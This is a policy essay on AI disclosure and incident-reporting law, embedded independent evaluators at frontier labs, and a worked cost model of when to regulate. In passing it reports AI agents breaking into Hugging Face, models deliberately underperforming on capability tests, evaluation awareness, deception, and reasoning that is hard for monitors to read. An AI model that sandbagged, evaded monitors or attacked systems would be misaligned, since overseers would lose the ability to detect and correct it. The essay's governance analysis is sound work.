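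California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories of incident involve physical harm that has already happened. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI objects that no developer can judge this with confidence.

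A developer that does have to report an incident in California can do so in a few lines. It must say when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the company was using the model internally. It must also give a "short and plain" account of events. Under SB 53, the state's emergency office can't demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. After the break-in, California's governor ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of a reportable incident. From January 2027, New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

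SB 53 also requires some disclosure before anything goes wrong. About every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The word "any" weakens this requirement considerably, because a developer that assesses its risks less thoroughly has less to report. The state also receives only a summary.

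SB 53 has a similar weakness in how it holds developers to their promises. Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer writes the framework and can revise it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an accusation by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal purposes alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the second document contains no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei said the arrangement was necessary for flexibility. Both men may be right. A company that expects the law to enforce its promises has a reason to promise less, and SB 53 sets no minimum for what a framework must promise.

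### Promises and bills in Washington

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises for this kind of disclosure. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

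According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

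Members of Congress have proposed writing inspection into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which has been enacted. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, much as drug law does for medicines. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

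### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have already given outsiders access without a law requiring it. OpenAI let the nonprofit METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in from its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later announced, in October, that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

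EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work at Anthropic's offices, on company equipment and with its internal tools. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove sensitive details. OpenAI followed in November with a similar arrangement for four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

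METR had been reviewing developers' safety claims for some time with less access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are particularly useful here because they compare the company's argument with the evidence behind it.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence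 to go on.

METR reached a similar verdict on the next report, which covered models as of July. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was very unlikely, but conceded that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

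That conclusion will not hold indefinitely. If models are safe because they lack certain abilities, the case for their safety weakens as they improve, and Anthropic would need evidence about what its models are inclined to do. Such evidence is harder to get when models' reasoning is shorter and they can recognize that they are being tested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, before the new access began. Even so, they saw examples that the public version left out, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not remove anything from it.

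The evaluators got much deeper access for their next assessment, but Anthropic also redacted much more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which was right.

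In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. Unlike Anthropic, they thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for raising that possibility.

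Deeper access therefore helped METR more than it helped the public. That may be reasonable if METR can be trusted, and its willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence in public is some reason to trust it. But developers choose which evaluators to admit. In an article on LawAI's website, the law professor Gabriel Weil and the New Jersey legislator Andrew Macurdy object that evaluators chosen this way have a conflict of interest and cannot impose serious consequences. METR, for example, cannot order better evidence or delay a model's release.

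Anthropic sometimes volunteers unflattering facts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the company's August report. Anthropic had exposed its models' chain of thought to grading, which can make written reasoning less revealing, and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also let unrestricted agents work with sensitive resources unmonitored. A rule that punished such admissions without requiring them would probably lead developers to disclose less.

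### What separates evidence from paperwork

A rule is easier to enforce if someone outside the company can see when it applies. A loan applicant knows when they have been refused and will notice if no explanation arrives, whereas a job candidate in New York may never learn that a tool rejected them. This difference probably matters more than the complexity of either system, because the impact ratio is simpler to produce than a faithful explanation of a neural network.

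LawAI wants to bring the same principle into California's incident law. Developers would have to report events such as an agent escaping its controls or launching a cyberattack, even if no one was harmed. They would not first have to decide whether the event had increased the risk of a catastrophe. They would also have to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. For the EU, LawAI suggests rewarding companies that report, much as aviation regulators protect people who report their own mistakes.

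More reports won't help if nobody checks them. When two public bodies reviewed the same 32 New York companies, one found a single violation and the other found 17, and the difference came entirely from how carefully they looked. Reports also need to be in a usable format. Firms sent the CFTC large amounts of data on swaps, but in formats its computers could not combine. California could publish a template for developers' summaries of internal risks, but LawAI doubts that the state can require companies to use it. Without a shared template, officials will struggle to compare developers.

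A disclosure also has to be precise enough that someone could show it was wrong. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey because it knew the questions and how many people had answered them. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most of what AI companies publish about losing control of their models is too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks talk of auditors is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and so no standards to audit against.

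Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in a company's success could interpret the results for themselves and judge whether the evaluators were any good. Anthropic's reason for its redactions shows a drawback, since rivals may use evidence about how quickly AI speeds up research to speed up their own. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, thinks the expertise of the evaluators at Anthropic and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as their access.

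Drug law overcame a shortage of evidence by making companies run trials they would not otherwise have run. Most AI disclosure rules are weaker because they only require companies to hand over what they already have. The summaries required by SB 53 are the clearest example. The EU's rules for frontier models go further because developers must run tests as well as report them, and the Commission can run its own. It is too early to tell how good the resulting evidence is, because the AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months. Outsiders also can't read the filings.

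Disclosure rules cannot make a company explain what it does not understand. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, and its human supervisors may not fully understand what they approve. LawAI has published a proposal for "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it to an independent auditor. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. According to the proposal, no known published safety regime for frontier AI requires developers to demonstrate this understanding before they continue. The audits would extend inspection from the model to the people who build it, and auditors would not need to be able to interpret the model's weights.

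## When does it pay to regulate early, and when to wait?

An early rule may be unnecessary or badly aimed, but a government that waits may discover a harm too late to correct it. Opacity and entrenchment both make waiting riskier, and a small calculation shows how much each matters.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a rule costs society 10, through compliance, delays and lost uses of a technology. The technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it causes 5 in damage at first and another 100 later unless the government corrects the problem. A late correction costs 30, because by then people depend on the technology. Regulators detect the harm in time with probability q, and if they do, there is a 90% chance that a correction is politically possible.

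The expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × (5 + 0.9q × 30 + (1 − 0.9q) × 100) = 21 − 12.6q.

Inside the brackets, the 5 is the damage that can't be avoided if the government waits, the 30 applies if it corrects the harm, and the 100 applies if it doesn't. An early rule that works perfectly prevents all of these losses, but it imposes a loss of 10 even if the technology is harmless.

If regulators have a 90% chance of detecting the harm in time, the expected loss from waiting is 9.66, slightly less than from the rule. If opacity cuts that chance to 50%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 14.7, and acting early is clearly better. The two choices have the same expected loss when the chance is about 87%.

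But first attempts at regulation often fail. If the early rule has only a 60% chance of working and nobody ever revises it, the expected loss from acting early is 10 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 105 = 18.4. Waiting is then better even if regulators detect only half of harms. So two people who agree on how dangerous a technology is can still disagree about when to regulate it, because one worries that opacity will hide harms and the other that early rules will be badly designed.

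A cheaper rule might only require companies to keep records and give regulators access to them. If it costs 2 and raises the chance of detection from 50% to 90%, the total is 2 + 9.66 = 11.66. That is better than waiting without records (14.7) or the unreliable early rule (18.4). An early rule would beat it only with at least a 92% chance of working. Keeping records is worth the cost only if it raises the chance of detection by at least 16 percentage points.

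Records help much less with entrenchment, which can prevent a correction even after regulators detect a harm. If q is the chance of detecting a harm and c is the chance that a correction is politically possible, the expected loss from waiting is 21 − 14qc. Losing the ability to correct harms therefore matters as much as losing the ability to detect them. Regulators who detect 90% of harms but can correct only half of those face the same loss, 14.7, as regulators who detect half and can correct 90% of those. The record-keeping rule has a net benefit of about 3 when c is 90% but only 0.8 when c is 50%, and below about 36% it does more harm than good.

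### What the example leaves out

The worst outcome in the example costs ten times as much as the rule. If it instead cost a hundred times as much as the rule, waiting would cost 26.4 even if regulators detected every harm, because politics would still block one correction in ten. Some harms also cannot be corrected, such as the spread of a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

The best time to regulate also depends on how quickly people learn, as it does in climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that acting early is better when learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon.

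Economists call the freedom to decide later an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies adopting AI. It notes that a delay counts as an option only if someone has a credible right to act later and will face a real decision about whether to use that right. A government gains little flexibility by waiting if it has no legal power to act later and no prospect of getting it.

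That power can change over time, although the example treats it as fixed. In 2000, hardly anyone in Congress voted to keep control of derivatives. Ten years later, after a crisis, a majority voted for strict rules. Lobbying can also weaken an early rule, because much of the expertise needed to write one is in the industry.

Finally, the example assumes that regulators learn at the same rate whether or not people use the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) separate what a company learns by expanding a technology from what it learns by waiting. Expansion can reveal harms but can't be undone, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. In their model, the company may know more than the regulator, and it gains more than society does if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad. They prove that the regulator best protects against the worst case by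 capping how far the company can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as it learns.

The cap guarantees a result at least as good as the regulator could get by using its own information to steer the technology directly, so a regulator with more information can guarantee a better result. But the regulator must measure expansion on a single scale, which is hard for AI models whose abilities appear unpredictably. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, contains something similar to the cap. It would let the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

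### The case against regulating too early

Opponents of early rules often argue that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write rules that fit it. Leicht says in *A Moving Target*, a summer 2025 essay, that the EU's AI Act had this problem twice. Its drafters first focused on finished systems, but then powerful general-purpose models appeared. The drafters added a threshold based on training computation, but developers began improving models by letting them reason for longer during use, which the threshold did not measure.

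Thresholds in law have since become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that dozens of models would soon pass the EU's 2023 threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, risked covering too few models. It would have applied only to those that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its leading system.

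Leicht also considers waiting for clearer signs, but finds them unreliable. The same chips can train many kinds of AI, so new data centres are weak evidence of what developers will build. Effects on jobs or growth are more informative, but they may appear only after a sudden jump in what models can do. This seems to be the weakest point in the case for delay, because it means regulators may also detect harm too late. In the worked example, if regulators had only a 20% chance of detecting harm in time, waiting would cost 18.5, almost exactly as much as the unreliable early rule.

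Leicht supports transparency rules, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, and he opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. He objects to comprehensive regulation, which he thinks nobody yet knows how to write.

The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, argues that a government gets more than one attempt. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. A government can correct that kind of mistake, although Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that rules tend to persist even when the evidence changes. The AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*.

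In the worked example, revision makes acting early less costly, but waiting still costs less. Suppose that if the unreliable rule fails, the government is where it would have been had it waited. With a 50% chance of detecting harm, acting early then costs 10 + 0.4 × 14.7 = 15.9, compared with 18.4 without revision and 14.7 for waiting.

### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid strict rules for now but prepare to impose them. They think that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can predict how. They argue that governments need years to hire experts and set up secure testing, so this preparation has to start before the danger is obvious.

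Winter and Bullock would start by making developers report to the government on their models, then add independent audits. Governments would also test models themselves, pay more to attract experts, protect whistleblowers and help companies guard their models' weights. Winter and Bullock consider the burden on companies negligible. They estimate that an abandoned American proposal would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The plan is radical mainly in how much public money it would use. They think a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth paying for.

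Winter and Bullock's plan is close to the record-keeping rule in the worked example and has the same weakness. It would help a government see a danger, but the government might still have to pass a law to respond. By their count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them to concentrate power, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. That is a good reason for caution, but without those powers their plan depends on legislators acting quickly or on agencies that already have enough authority.

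Other proposals give similar priority to inspection. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that reducing uncertainty about the risks may be the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that even a rule requiring approval before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to test each new model. With only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than waiting for an industry of private assessors to develop. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* agrees that the government has to start the testing, because no independent private market for it exists yet.

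The SAFE AI Act would create some of these powers in an awkward sequence, because the government could stop a dangerous model well before it had the full system for identifying one. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about seven more versions of its leading model in that time.

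### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators could also vote now for a rule that takes effect only if AI reaches a certain level of ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments of this kind. For example, if a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, its developer would have to put agreed safeguards in place. Until then, as Transformer explained in 2024, companies would only need to have a plan and test their models regularly.

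This approach looks very attractive in the worked example. Suppose the tests cost 2 and identify a harmful technology 90% of the time, early enough for a rule costing 10 to prevent all the damage. If the tests miss it, the full damage follows. The expected cost is 2 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 105) = 5.9, compared with 10 for acting now. Society pays for the main rule only if the trigger is met, and the rule then takes effect without another vote. But if the tests identify only half of harmful technologies, the expected cost rises to 13.5, more than acting now. False alarms also add to the cost.

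Leicht doubts that good triggers exist for bringing a rule into force. A vague trigger leaves companies unsure whether the rule applies, and companies can manipulate a precise one, for instance by making a model underperform on the test. OpenAI has said it probably could not reliably detect GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming. Even honest experts may disagree about whether a model has met the condition, as METR and Anthropic did over automated research. Leicht adds that politicians get little credit for passing a law that has no immediate effect.

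*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already done things, such as deceiving people, that might have triggered a pause if anyone had written the conditions in 2020. This suggests that people easily get used to a warning sign once it arrives. It isn't evidence that governments break promises to pause, because nobody had made one.

The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 proposal avoids some of this difficulty by applying rules to companies instead of models, so a developer can't escape them by having its model do poorly on a test. But regulators would still need another way to tell when one of those companies' models has become dangerous.

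### Rules with an expiry date

If a rule has an expiry date, legislators must vote again to keep it. Suppose the early rule costs 5 before that date and 5 after it, and always works while in force. If the technology is harmless, the rule lapses and society saves the second 5. If it is harmful, legislators renew the rule only if regulators recognise the danger and renewal is politically possible. Otherwise, society suffers the later damage of 100.

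If the chance of recognising the danger is 90%, the expiring rule costs 9.6, slightly less than the 10 for a permanent rule. If the chance is 50%, the expiring rule costs 16.5. An expiry date is therefore a bad way to handle an opaque technology unless the rule also produces evidence about whether it is still needed. That evidence can be scarce even for a transparent technology, because a rule that works prevents the harm that would show it is needed.

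Congress can also make a ban on regulation temporary. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws. One version of the moratorium would have lasted ten years and another five. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would block state laws so broadly.

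Congress can also postpone an expiry date. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the same draft bill would extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information through 2035.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

The case for acting early is stronger when waiting could destroy evidence that regulators need, such as a model's chain of thought. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the chain of thought and details of the model's architecture. Developers would also report how easy the reasoning is to follow, whether it matches the model's actual computation, how much harmful behaviour gets past their monitors, and how much better those monitors do with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google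 DeepMind have each reported only some of this.

Disclosure might not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo suggest that voluntary agreements, national laws or international agreements could stop competition from making reasoning less readable. They think the right choice depends on how the burden on developers compares with the benefit to society. Whichever option is right, they want governments to build ways of checking compliance now. Redwood Research wants companies to report regularly on how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, with outsiders verifying the reports.

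A ban on designs that don't reason in words at all would probably cause the least disruption now, since nobody has confirmed that any frontier model uses one. Once several companies depended on such designs, going back could mean slower or less capable products. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* calls these designs the most worrying threat. But the ban would not cover a model like Astra, which still writes out some of its reasoning. It could also repeat the mistake Leicht describes if researchers later found a better way to read a model's internal activity. A government could reduce that risk by allowing any design whose developer could show that monitors work as well on it as on models that reason in words.

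Readable reasoning helps catch problems only if someone monitors it. OpenAI said its monitoring system would probably have caught its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the system was not running at the time.

### When disclosure makes things worse

A disclosure rule can create false assurance if officials relax after reading a favourable report. In the worked example, if reassuring reports cut the chance of detecting harm from 50% to 40%, the record-keeping rule would cost 18 in total, compared with 14.7 for having no rule. Davies and Bearman note that developers' disclosures about monitorability rely largely on private tests that outsiders struggle to repeat, so they want evaluators inside the companies, or an independent body, to check the results with deeper access.

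Disclosure can also entrench large firms. If reporting costs $5 million a year (another invented figure), that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue but 25% for one with $20 million. Winter and Bullock accept that onerous reports could harm innovation, and want the most detailed duties to apply only to frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois also focus on the most powerful models. Exempting small companies protects them, but the cut-off needs regular updating, as SB 1047 showed.

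If a rule drove out smaller developers, customers of the remaining ones would have fewer alternatives, and regulators would find it harder to order a model withdrawn. Suppose the record-keeping rule raised the chance of detecting harm to 90% but cut the chance that a correction was politically possible from 90% to 70%. Its total cost would be 14.2, so the added entrenchment would cancel most of the benefit of reducing opacity.
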